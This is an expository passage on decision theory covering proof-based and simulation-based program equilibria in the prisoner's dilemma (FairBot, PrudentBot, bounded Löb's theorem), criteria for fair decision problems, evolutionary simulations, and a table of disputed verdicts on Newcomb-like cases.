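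*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits the idea to J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee, who described such programs before Tennenholtz did. It also explains that the idea isn't enough, because two programmers who both want to cooperate have to agree on every character of the code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) notes that adding a comment to one copy makes both programs defect, even though the comment doesn't change how that copy runs. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but only ones she had thought of. Logically causal agents that use different approximations of the same theory fail to cooperate for a similar reason.

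### FairBot

FairBot examines what the opponent does instead of how its code is written. It looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the opponent cooperates with it. If there is one, FairBot cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though they seem bound to defect because each needs a proof about the other, which in turn needs a proof about the first. When Andrew Critch asked about 100 computer science students and faculty to predict the outcome of a version of this game, around 95% predicted defection. Slepnev, who also devised the proof-based agent with a halting oracle, first proved that the two programs cooperate. Barasz and his co-authors give a proof that works even if the two FairBots are written differently. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates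 with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. From the code, PA proves that if B is provable, then A is true, and that if A is provable, then B is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable separately.
3. So PA proves that if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are both true.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

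The self-fulfilling proof leads to a good outcome here, unlike in the five-and-ten problem, because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates and defects otherwise. The argument depends on what the programs do, so they can be written in different programming languages. They can also search for proofs from different axioms, provided that both sets of axioms can prove every theorem of some shared system strong enough for the argument.

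### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates whatever it reads. It gets 2 from that game when it could have had 3. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot both meet the two conditions. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires showing that PA doesn't prove a falsehood about DefectBot, which PA can't prove about itself.

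These are the payoffs to the program in each row:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Among these four programs, PrudentBot does at least as well as any alternative against every opponent. It can do so only because it tests the opponent against a third program. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with every program, and it can prove that FairBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. A program that uses only provable facts about how the opponent acts toward it therefore can't distinguish CooperateBot from FairBot, and has to cooperate with both.

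Barasz and colleagues think that people who feel it is wrong to exploit CooperateBot are picturing it as a trusting person, and they offer a deliberately silly example. A woman with a cold is deciding whether to go out and risk infecting her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, where it might start an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, yet she has no reason to repay it by spreading it. If she cared about the virus as she does about her friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma, so the objection to exploiting CooperateBot is an objection to the payoffs.

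### Searching for proofs up to a limit

FairBot might have to search forever, so nobody can run it as described. Critch limits it to proofs of at most *k* symbols and has it defect if none of them proves that its opponent cooperates. Later papers call this program DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

The previous argument has a gap when the programs can only search proofs of at most *k* symbols, because the proof that both cooperate may be longer. Critch closes the gap with a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let p(*k*) be a sentence about the limit *k*, such as "DupocBot with limit *k* cooperates with itself". Suppose the proof system can prove, for all *k* at once, that if p(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* symbols, then p(*k*) is true. Then it can prove p(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

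The premise holds for DupocBot because a short enough proof of its cooperation would make it cooperate. The resulting proof also fits within the limit. One general proof of fixed length covers every large *k*, and applying it to a particular *k* mainly requires writing *k* down, which takes a number of symbols proportional to log *k*. For large *k*, the total length is far less than *k*, so both copies find the proof and cooperate.

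Critch extends the result to programs with different code and different limits on proof length. Two such programs will cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other does. Both limits have to be large enough, and each program has to allow longer proofs for opponents with longer code.

### A program that trusts by default

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses DupocBot's rule. It never exploits an opponent, since it defects only after proving that the opponent defects. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that two CupodBots with large limits defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks friendlier than DupocBot. The proof is the same as for two DupocBots, with cooperation and defection swapped. A short proof that they defect would make them defect, so by the bounded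 theorem such a proof exists, and they find it.

Critch and his co-authors conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. Because the programs are mirror images, one would expect them to choose opposite acts, and DupocBot would have to be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector. This argument isn't a proof, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker. If the proof system represents the two acts differently, a proof about cooperation might be shorter than the matching proof about defection.

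Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, remove the difference by specifying a symmetrical proof system. They start with PA and add two symbols, one for each act. An extra axiom states that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. If we swap the two act symbols throughout a valid proof, the result is a valid proof of the swapped sentence, with exactly the same length. (The system's names for programs also have to change correctly under the swap, and the authors construct names that do.)

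It follows that DupocBot's search succeeds exactly when the matching search by its mirror image, CupodBot, succeeds. The two programs therefore choose opposite acts, and since no program can exploit DupocBot, it defects and CupodBot cooperates. This holds for every limit *k*, not just large ones. DupocBot finds no proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot finds no proof that DupocBot defects, although both statements are true. The result settles the conjecture for this proof system. In a system without the symmetry, matching proofs could still differ in length.

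Duclaux and colleagues also correct a mistake in the earlier work. Critch and his co-authors had stated that a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" would cooperate with CooperateBot. With a large limit, the program defects against everything, including CooperateBot. A proof that it defects would also prove the conditional, because the first half would be false, and the program would then defect. The bounded theorem therefore implies that it does defect. This is another spurious proof like those in the five-and-ten problem.

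A program that cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" doesn't have this fault. A short proof that it defects would make it cooperate, so no such proof exists if the proof system is sound. Critch and his co-authors prove that two of these programs cooperate with each other and that each cooperates with DupocBot.

### Checking the results by machine

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues formalized them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months. Readers need to trust only the ten definitions behind the results, an existing library of mathematical logic, and Lean itself, not the agents.

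More than half of the code, about 96,000 lines, supports the bounded version of Löb's theorem. Critch had derived the theorem from assumptions about how efficiently a proof system can check its own proofs. In the 2022 paper, he and his co-authors assumed that checking a proof takes a number of symbols proportional to its length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a much weaker bound, which grows as the sixteenth power of the length, and show that it is enough to derive the theorem.

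The Lean version covers all 78 pairings of twelve programs and determines the outcome of 69. The other nine outcomes depend on an open question about proof lengths. To predict a program that acts because its search failed, an opponent needs a proof that the search failed. The system can always prove this by checking every possible proof up to the length limit, but the resulting proof is enormous. Nobody knows whether a proof about as short as the limit exists.

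PrudentBot has this problem because it must prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The unlimited version uses PA+1 for that step. For a version limited to *k* symbols, no stronger system is available, only a higher limit. Duclaux and colleagues use the same limit for both of its searches and show that it still defects against CooperateBot. Against DupocBot or a copy of itself, it cooperates if the proof of failure fits within *k* symbols, and otherwise both programs defect. Its most attractive property, cooperation with other careful programs, therefore remains unproved when both searches have the same limit.

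It is also unknown how large *k* must be for two DupocBots to cooperate. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but does not give its value. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists calculating an explicit threshold as an open problem and suggests starting with two specific programs in a weak proof system.

### Simulating the opponent

A program could also predict its opponent by running the opponent's code. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever halts. Caspar Oesterheld solved the problem in 2019 with a program called ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

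When two of these programs meet, each run has a probability ε of being the last in the chain of simulations, so a chain contains 1/ε runs on average, or ten if ε is 10%. The innermost program cooperates, the program that simulated it copies its move, and so on up to the top. The two programs therefore always cooperate, even though each run cooperates unconditionally only with probability ε.

To see whether another program could do better against it, let *q* be the probability that the other program cooperates. It receives the same input in a simulation as in the real game, so *q* is the same in both. The grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. With the payoffs used here, a player starts from 1, gains 2 if the opponent cooperates and loses 1 if she cooperates herself. The other program's expected payoff is:

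1 + 2 × [ε + (1 − ε)*q*] − *q* = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*q*

If ε is below one half, the payoff rises with *q*, so the other program does best by always cooperating, which earns it 2. With ε at 10%, always defecting earns only 1.2. Two grounded FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium. A smaller ε lowers the payoff from defecting but makes the simulations longer.

Unlike FairBot, this program is slightly exploitable, because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot and so averages a payoff of 1 − ε against it. Like FairBot, it cooperates with CooperateBot. It needs no proofs, but it works with opponents that use them. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that a grounded FairBot and a proof-based FairBot cooperate in equilibrium. The grounded program is certain to cooperate if the proof-based one does, whether or not it simulates its opponent,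 and this is enough for Löb's theorem to apply.

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer examine how far the method extends. With two players, the simulations behave like a repeated game, in which each deeper level stands for an earlier round and the program copies the opponent's previous move. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so one run leads to 2 × (1 − ε) further runs on average. If ε is below one half, this average exceeds one, and the simulations can multiply without end. The programs can avoid this if they share a source of random numbers, which lets all the simulations at a given depth stop together.

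Oesterheld also argues that simulation takes less computation than searching for proofs. Critch and colleagues accept that checking every string of symbols in alphabetical order takes exponentially long, but point out that the theorem holds whatever the order. If two DupocBots try the known proof of their cooperation first, they finish almost immediately. They would still have to search for a proof when facing an unfamiliar opponent.

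### Choosing which program to submit

None of these programs works out what is best for its author. FairBot's code doesn't use the payoffs, so it would cooperate with its copy even in a game where both players would do better by defecting. Its programmer decided in advance that mutual cooperation was worth having and wrote a rule that secures it, whereas a UDT agent is supposed to find such a rule itself.

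The definition of program equilibrium doesn't identify the right rule either, because many pairs of programs satisfy it. Two DefectBots are in equilibrium, since an author who knows that the other program always defects can't get more than 1. More generally, programs that punish any departure from an agreed plan can support every outcome that gives each player more than she could guarantee herself. With slightly different payoffs, Duclaux and colleagues found three kinds of equilibrium among just eight programs: one in which everyone cooperates, one in which everyone defects, and one in which the programs' authors randomise and both programs cooperate 11/18 of the time.

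They also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. Either all or 96% of 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, depending on the answer to the open question about proof lengths. This is a reason to expect cooperation where such selection operates over many games, but it doesn't settle which program to submit in a single game against a stranger.

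Barasz and colleagues explain that no program does best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. They suggest that PrudentBot may be good enough against the opponents one is likely to meet, but they have no formal definition of "likely to meet". Each author therefore needs beliefs about which programs the others will submit.

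Games with several good outcomes add a bargaining problem. If three players must divide a prize and lose it unless a majority agrees on a split, reading each other's code doesn't determine which split to choose. Each author wants to submit a program that accepts only a large share. If two of them do, they may get nothing, as in the commitment races between updateless agents.

Reading source code also leaves part of the dispute between causal and logical theories unresolved. As with similarity scores, even a causal decision theorist has reason to submit FairBot if she expects to face another FairBot. But the theories still disagree about what a program should do once it is running. Critch imagines two FairBots on separate computers that are about to print their answers at the same moment. What one prints has no effect on the other, so causal reasoning implies that it would do better to print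 "defect". Critch replies that this supposed improvement is impossible, because no program can defect against FairBot and have FairBot cooperate. A causal theorist can accept this and still distinguish the best program from the best act, as in Newcomb's problem.

Some researchers have begun to automate the choice of program. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Lin, Zhu and colleagues have a language model read an opponent's code, write a program in response, and revise it using the payoffs it earns and the results of software tests. The players take turns improving their programs, and the method solved several simple coordination games and a task in which agents gather food on a grid. Because each revision responds to the opponent's current program, the outcome can depend on which programs the players start with. In the prisoner's dilemma, CliqueBot and DefectBot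 are each a best response to themselves, so if both players run CliqueBot, or both run DefectBot, neither has a reason to change.

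## What makes a test case fair

As Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory*, FDT's supporters judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agents who follow it. By that standard, anyone could discredit any theory by inventing a problem that penalises its followers, just as a programmer can write an opponent that defeats any given program. The standard therefore needs a rule about which problems count.

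### Rewards for acts and rewards for theories

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an "alphabetical decision theory", which picks the act that comes first alphabetically. It gives bad advice in most situations, but it would do best if a reliable predictor rewarded exactly the agents who follow it. A causal decision theorist could say that Newcomb's problem favours one-boxers in the same arbitrary way.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "this problem rewards irrationality" can explain why a theory with known faults succeeds in an isolated case. It can't be the whole argument against a new theory, because the two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is irrational. They add that the payout in Newcomb's problem doesn't depend on how an agent reaches her decision. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, including an agent who always picks the option that comes first alphabetically, since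 "one box" comes before "two boxes".

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. Her behaviour has to include what she would do if she saw something different, or the transparent version of Newcomb's problem wouldn't qualify. The criterion excludes problems in which a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to agents who follow EDT, or to agents who would two-box in some other problem. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every problem, but they could not construct an intuitively fair one in which FDT does worse than a rival.

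A two-boxer can agree that Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense. Lewis defended two-boxing by arguing that the million was already out of reach when the two-boxer chose, and that remains true if the predictor filled the boxes based only on the predicted act. Meeting the criterion answers the complaint about discrimination, but it doesn't establish that payoffs measure rationality.

### Problems as functions

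To make the criterion exact, we can treat a decision problem as a program with a slot for an agent. The program may call the agent as often as it likes, giving it an input and seeing which act it returns, but may not read its code. Benya Fallenstein expressed the resulting condition in provability logic. For a problem P and any two agents A and B:

(A ↔ B) → (P(A) ↔ P(B))

In words, if A and B take the same act, they get the same outcome. Fallenstein calls such a problem extensional.

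Whether Newcomb's problem is extensional depends on how the predictor works. Suppose she fills box B only if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the agent takes one box. One agent always takes one box, while another takes one box if PA is consistent and both boxes if it isn't. PA is consistent, so both agents take one box. But PA can't prove its own consistency, so the predictor finds a proof only for the first agent and leaves the second with an empty box. FairBot also treats these two kinds of agent differently.

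The criterion may also exclude games against FDT's own followers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of $10, and both get nothing if the other player rejects it. An FDT responder might accept $1 from a machine that always demands $9, but reject the same offer from someone who demands $9 because she expects the responder to give in. The proposer's payoff then depends on how she decides, which makes the game unfair to her. One critic objected that if "fair" leaves out such games, it is misleading to claim that FDT-like theories are best on fair problems.

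### A problem for every theory

Even an extensional problem can be rigged against a particular theory, as the LessWrong contributor drnickbone showed with a variant of Newcomb's problem. Before the player arrives, Omega simulates a TDT agent facing the same problem and puts $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent takes one box. A TDT player reasons that her choice and the simulated one are outputs of the same computation, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT player takes both and gets $1,001,000. If box A held almost $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, the CDT player would get nearly twice as much as the TDT player.

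Omega never checks which theory the player follows, and anyone who took both boxes would get the same payoff. But if TDT recommended taking both boxes, the simulated agent would have taken both too, and box B would be empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares raise a similar case in a footnote, where someone has a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. They would like to compare Fiona's result with that of a CDT agent in a game that punishes acting like the CDT agent, but they don't know a general way to translate problems from one theory to another.

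Treating the theories symmetrically doesn't always remove the disadvantage. Suppose Omega tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent, who takes both boxes, or a TDT agent, who takes only box B. Box B is then full half the time, so a TDT player gets $500,000 on average and a CDT player gets $501,000. The CDT player's higher payoff depends on the TDT agent taking only box B. If TDT agents took both boxes, box B would always be empty and everyone would get $1,000, so the TDT player can't do better by switching.

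Choosing at random doesn't always solve the problem either. In another of drnickbone's problems, Omega puts a prize in whichever of ten boxes a simulated TDT agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. A TDT player wins at most 10% of the time. If TDT's best response is to choose each box with equal probability, the prize goes in box 1, and any other agent who works this out takes that box and wins.

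Fallenstein turned the idea into a theorem about every decision theory expressible in a certain form of provability logic. For any such theory T, there is an "evil" problem whose payoffs depend on what T would do in that same problem. The fixed-point theorem of provability logic allows this self-reference. An agent gets the second-best outcome for doing the same as T and the best outcome for doing anything else. T therefore gets the second-best outcome, while a simple rival that works out what T would do and does something else gets the best.

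### What optimality over a class can mean

Because of evil problems, no theory of this kind does best on every extensional problem, but supporters of the newer theories can still make weaker claims. In 2014 Daniel Hintze compared theories by dominance, where one theory dominates another if it does well on every problem where the other does well, and also on some where the other does badly. Hintze argued that TDT dominates CDT and EDT, and that UDT dominates TDT. Such a ranking depends on which problems the comparison includes.

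Following earlier work with Kenny Easwaran and Soares, Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem, we can add a finite set of true axioms to PA so that modal UDT, the proof-based version of UDT, gets the best available outcome. The proof relies on the fact that an extensional problem amounts to a table listing the outcome of each act. If we add the true table to the axioms, UDT can prove what the best act leads to, and takes that act.

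This result is compatible with the theorem about evil problems, because each set of axioms produces a different version of UDT, which has its own evil problem. No single version does best on every problem, even though each problem has some version that does best on it. The result is also weaker than it sounds, since the added axioms supply exactly the information that an agent would ordinarily have to work out.

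Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version, which Fallenstein also proved. In this version, modal UDT does at least as well as a given rival on an extensional problem if it can prove what the rival does there and what outcome the rival gets. On Christiano's account, the rival wins an evil problem by thinking longer than UDT and so working out what UDT does. Its advantage is extra knowledge, and UDT could do as well if someone told it the rival's choice.

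### Whether the agent's beliefs fit the problem

The fairness criterion also requires accurate beliefs. Demski examined this requirement in a 2026 essay, contrasting two views of what decision theory is for. On the advice view, a theorist takes an agent's beliefs and options as given and tells her what to do. On the design view, the theorist chooses a decision procedure, puts it into a problem and sees how well it does.

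Demski's formal definition follows the design view. A decision problem is a function, possibly with some randomness, that takes a procedure and returns a history of events and a utility. Whenever the function calls the procedure, it supplies a set of beliefs and a set of available acts. The problem is calibrated for a procedure if those beliefs match what happens when that procedure is in place.

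The smoking lesion problem is not calibrated for a CDT agent. In its description, smokers are much more likely than abstainers to have the lesion. But if we put a thousand CDT agents into the problem, all of them smoke, whether or not they have the lesion, so smoking is no evidence of having it. If an agent knows that she follows CDT, she can't believe both that the statistics are true and that they apply to agents like her. Demski argues that an agent's poor performance shouldn't count against her decision theory when the problem gave her false beliefs.

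Calibration creates a different difficulty for EDT, because an agent with accurate beliefs assigns probability zero to acts she never takes, and EDT can't evaluate such acts. One remedy is to assume that she occasionally takes each act by accident. If these accidents are unrelated to the lesion, an agent who normally abstains will find that smoking isn't evidence of cancer, and EDT will then favour smoking. The standard objection to EDT therefore depends on the agent believing in a correlation that her own behaviour wouldn't produce.

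Lewis rejected a similar defence of EDT. He agreed that a fully rational agent, who knows herself, couldn't face such a problem, but he thought decision theory should also guide people whose self-knowledge is imperfect. That demand is reasonable if decision theory is meant to give advice, but a designer has less reason to accept it, because nobody would deliberately give an agent false beliefs about itself. Demski concedes that real agents are often badly mistaken, and treats calibration as a simple substitute for a theory of how they learn.

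The essay offers two definitions of calibration:

- Observation calibration: the agent's probabilities match the true probabilities given what she observes.
- Subjective-state calibration: her probabilities are correct on average over all the occasions when the problem calls her with those beliefs, including calls that a predictor makes only to find out what she would do.

The transparent Newcomb problem is observation-calibrated but not subjective-state calibrated. To make its prediction, Omega runs the agent with the belief that box B is full. This belief is true whenever she really sees a full box, so the problem meets the first definition. But Omega may also run her with this belief when the box is empty, and then the belief is false. To meet the second definition, she must believe only that the box appears full, and allow for the possibility that Omega is imagining her. An agent who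 updates on what she sees then has a reason to leave the $1,000, because her choice may determine whether Omega fills the box.

The choice of definition affects which theories look good. If we require observation calibration and score procedures by their average payoff, UDT is optimal and an agent that updates in the ordinary way does worse in some problems. Subjective-state calibration gives updating agents the information they need to do well. Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, but acknowledges that the two may be equally general.

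UDT also has a drawback under Demski's definition, because it needs a prior that the problem doesn't provide. A problem supplies the agent's current beliefs, which are enough for EDT, and for CDT if they include causal information. For UDT, the designer must build the prior into the procedure. UDT therefore defines a best procedure for each observation-calibrated problem, but no single procedure that is best for all of them. This matters little for agents such as AIXI, whose definition already includes a prior, but more when nobody knows what the prior should contain, such as which mathematical truths. Demski suggests that the problem could supply the prior along with the current beliefs, which would lead to a form of open-minded updatelessness.

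### Two questions or one

Some philosophers think these comparisons are misconceived because CDT evaluates acts while UDT evaluates policies. MacAskill holds that a causal theorist can say both that defecting against a twin is the right act and that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. He also sees no reason to judge an agent's choice by how she fares in possible worlds other than her own. He argues that CDT and EDT could win by that standard too if their supporters picked the worlds. One reply is that the theories aren't symmetrical, because CDT and EDT agents would often choose FDT for later problems, whereas an FDT agent would keep FDT.

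A related objection is that comparing payoffs assumes an answer to what counts as the agent. A "genetic decision theory", for example, would count everyone with the same genes as one agent. It would tell identical twins to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, so they would earn more than twins who follow CDT. But it gets this result by redefining the problem so that both twins are the same agent. FDT is open to the same charge if it identifies the agent with an algorithm. One reader answered that genetic decision theory would lose to a player with the same genes but a different decision theory, and doubted that TDT had a corresponding weakness. That makes algorithms a better basis than genes for predicting behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should be identified with its algorithm or its genes.

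Demski rejects separating questions about acts from questions about policies. On this view, an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and assessing each act in isolation leaves out what makes them one agent's decisions. Demski still allows that someone might refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging because she wants utility in the actual world. For her, the coin toss result is partly information about what to value. An agent who treated every fact this way would update fully, while one who was certain of her values would never update. Demski calls this picture incomplete.

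### An evolutionary contest

Noah Topper hoped to settle the dispute by experiment. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* simulates populations whose members reproduce according to their payoffs. Topper leaves out EDT because of its "problems and unpopularity", so the simulations compare FDT with CDT and some simpler strategies.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. A population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and defectors, who stand in for CDT agents. Each player receives a signal that identifies the opponent's type correctly 90% of the time. In every generation, the agents play 100 rounds against random opponents. The program then copies 1% of them, removes 1%, and changes 0.1% to a random type. High scorers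 are more likely to be copied, and low scorers are more likely to be removed.

FDT agents cooperate only when the signal identifies the opponent as another FDT agent. Their expected payoff in the first generation is 6.8, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they eventually dominate the population. They also spread when Topper starts with a large majority of CDT agents, if there are mutations. When the signal is at most 60% accurate, FDT agents always defect and have no advantage. They begin to dominate at around 65% accuracy.

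The design accounts for much of this. Topper stipulates that two FDT agents who receive the same signal always make the same choice, so the simulation doesn't test whether an agent could discover that correlation. A simple rule to cooperate with one's own type would produce the same behavior. The population also contains no impostors. If everyone else followed FDT, a defector who sent FDT's signal would get 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 per game, while the FDT agents would get 6.7 from one another. Such defectors would spread until the signal stopped being useful. Topper also acknowledges the oddity that FDT agents defect whenever the signal is wrong, even when the whole population follows FDT.

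In another game, players guess a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two thirds of the average guess. The population starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and random guessers. In the first round, FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right, and CDT agents guess 23.68. The population eventually settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. But Topper programmed the CDT agents to ignore one another when estimating the average, which the paper concedes is "perhaps rather shallow". CDT allows an agent to forecast accurately what other CDT agents will do. If the CDT agents included one another in the estimate, both types would guess 20 and neither would have an advantage.

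The transparent Newcomb simulation bears most directly on the dispute about fairness. In it, 3,000 agents, half FDT and half CDT, face a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Box A holds $1,000, and box B holds $10,000 when it is full. FDT agents average $9,910 and CDT agents $1,100, so FDT quickly takes over. When Topper chose the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs.

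These averages include everyone who enters the problem, and most CDT agents find box B empty. Among agents who see a full box, those who take both get $11,000 and those who take one get $10,000. If reproduction depended only on how agents did after seeing a full box, CDT would win. Topper's program selects for the average over all entrants, the measure that FDT's supporters already favour and causal theorists reject.

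## Disputed verdicts in the test cases

Much of the dispute is about individual cases in which one theory's advice looks plainly wrong. An asterisk marks a cell on which a theory's defenders disagree among themselves.

| Case | CDT | EDT | TDT | UDT or FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect | cooperate* | cooperate | cooperate |
| Newcomb's problem | two boxes* | one box* | one box | one box |
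| Smoking lesion | smoke | abstain* | smoke | smoke |
| Transparent Newcomb | two boxes | two boxes | two boxes | one box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | don't pay | don't pay | don't pay | pay |
| Counterfactual mugging | don't pay | don't pay | don't pay | pay |
| Death in Damascus | stay or flee* | stay | stay | stay |
| Random Coin | don't buy | buy | buy | buy |
| Death on Olympus | don't climb | climb | climb | climb |
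| Psychopath Button | usually don't press* | don't press | don't press | don't press |
| Murder Lesion | shoot or don't* | don't shoot | shoot | shoot |
| Adversarial Offer | buy a box* | buy nothing | buy nothing | buy nothing |
| XOR blackmail | don't pay | pay | don't pay | don't pay |
| Bomb | Right | Right | Right | Left* |
| Schwarz's blackmail | pay | pay | pay | don't pay |
| Procreation | no children | no children | no children | children |

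The TDT column assumes the causal reading of the theory and an agent that updates on everything it sees. Most of its entries extend TDT's rule to cases philosophers devised later. Troll Bridge and Agent Simulates Predictor are missing because their outcomes depend on how an agent reasons and for how long, as well as on which theory it follows.

The asterisks in the EDT column come from two refinements that Yudkowsky and Soares mention, Jeffrey's requirement that a choice be ratifiable and Ellery Eells's "tickle defence". On the tickle defence, an agent who notices her craving already has evidence that she has the lesion, so she learns nothing more by smoking. With either refinement, an EDT agent smokes in the lesion problem and takes two boxes in Newcomb's. If Lewis is right that the twin case is a Newcomb problem, she should also defect against a twin.

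The causal theorist Wolfgang Spohn defends an unusual version of CDT that recommends taking one box. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that ordinary CDT also recommends this if the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts.

### Appointments with Death

Gibbard and Harper introduced Death in Damascus, and Soares and Levinstein use a version in which only fleeing costs money. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He predicted yesterday where she would be, he is never wrong, and he must go to the city he predicted. She can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. She values her life at $1,000 and loses it if she and Death are in the same city.

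EDT and FDT agents expect to die wherever they go, so they stay and save the dollar that fleeing would cost. A CDT agent can't settle on a choice. Suppose she is 90% sure that she will stay, and therefore that Death is in Damascus. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899. But once she leans towards fleeing, she has reason to think that Death is in Aleppo, and staying looks better.

The philosopher James Joyce says she should keep revising her probabilities until the two acts have equal value, which happens when she is 50.05% sure that she will stay. Joyce then permits either act. Frank Arntzenius thinks that CDT settles only what she should believe at that point, not what she should do.

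*New paper* (2017), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), exaggerates when it claims that a CDT agent will give up "arbitrary amounts of utility" to flee. If fleeing costs *c* dollars, her equilibrium probability of fleeing is ½ − *c*/2,000. It falls to 25% at $500 and to zero at $1,000, the value of her life.

In Arif Ahmed's Random Coin, the mistake, if it is one, costs more. Fleeing is now free, and a merchant offers the agent a $1 coin she can toss to decide whether to flee. Death can foresee whether she buys it but not how it will land. Without the coin she is certain to die. With it she has an even chance of living, so buying is worth $499, and EDT and FDT agents buy. A CDT agent holds fixed the probability *p* that Death is in Damascus. She values staying at (1 − *p*) × $1,000 and fleeing at *p* × $1,000, so at least one of them is always worth $500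 or more. Buying the coin is worth the average of the two minus $1, or $499, so she declines it and dies. Soares and Levinstein allow that some other version of CDT might buy the coin.

They offer Death on Olympus as a problem for every standard version. The agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501. Her payoffs are:

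| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Go to Aleppo** | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **Stay in Damascus** | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Climb Olympus** | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Either city is better than Olympus wherever Death is, so a CDT agent picks a city and gets nothing. EDT and FDT agents climb Olympus and get $500. Soares and Levinstein know of only one causal theory that might be an exception, Spohn's. The example has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, because the agents who get more choose an act that is worse in every possible state. Someone who takes both boxes on grounds of dominance can reject Olympus for the same reason.

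In two other unstable cases, the outcome depends on the agent's own nature instead of on a predictor. One is Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, in which the agent can press a button that would kill every psychopath. She would like a world without psychopaths but would much rather live with them than die, and she thinks only a psychopath would press the button. Under Joyce's method, a CDT agent ends up nearly sure that she won't press it. If being a psychopath consists in how one would act, an FDT agent never presses it, because her decision procedure then determines whether she is a psychopath.

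In Murder Lesion, an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and holding fire 0. One person in five has a brain lesion; 80% of them shoot, and they always miss. Of the others, 10% shoot, and they always hit. Two thirds of shooters therefore have the lesion, so an EDT agent values shooting at about −17 and holds fire. A CDT agent is indifferent when she is 25% sure that she has the lesion. With these figures, that happens when she is about 32% likely to shoot. (Soares and Levinstein give 25% for shooting too, which is right only if shooting is almost perfect evidence of the lesion.)

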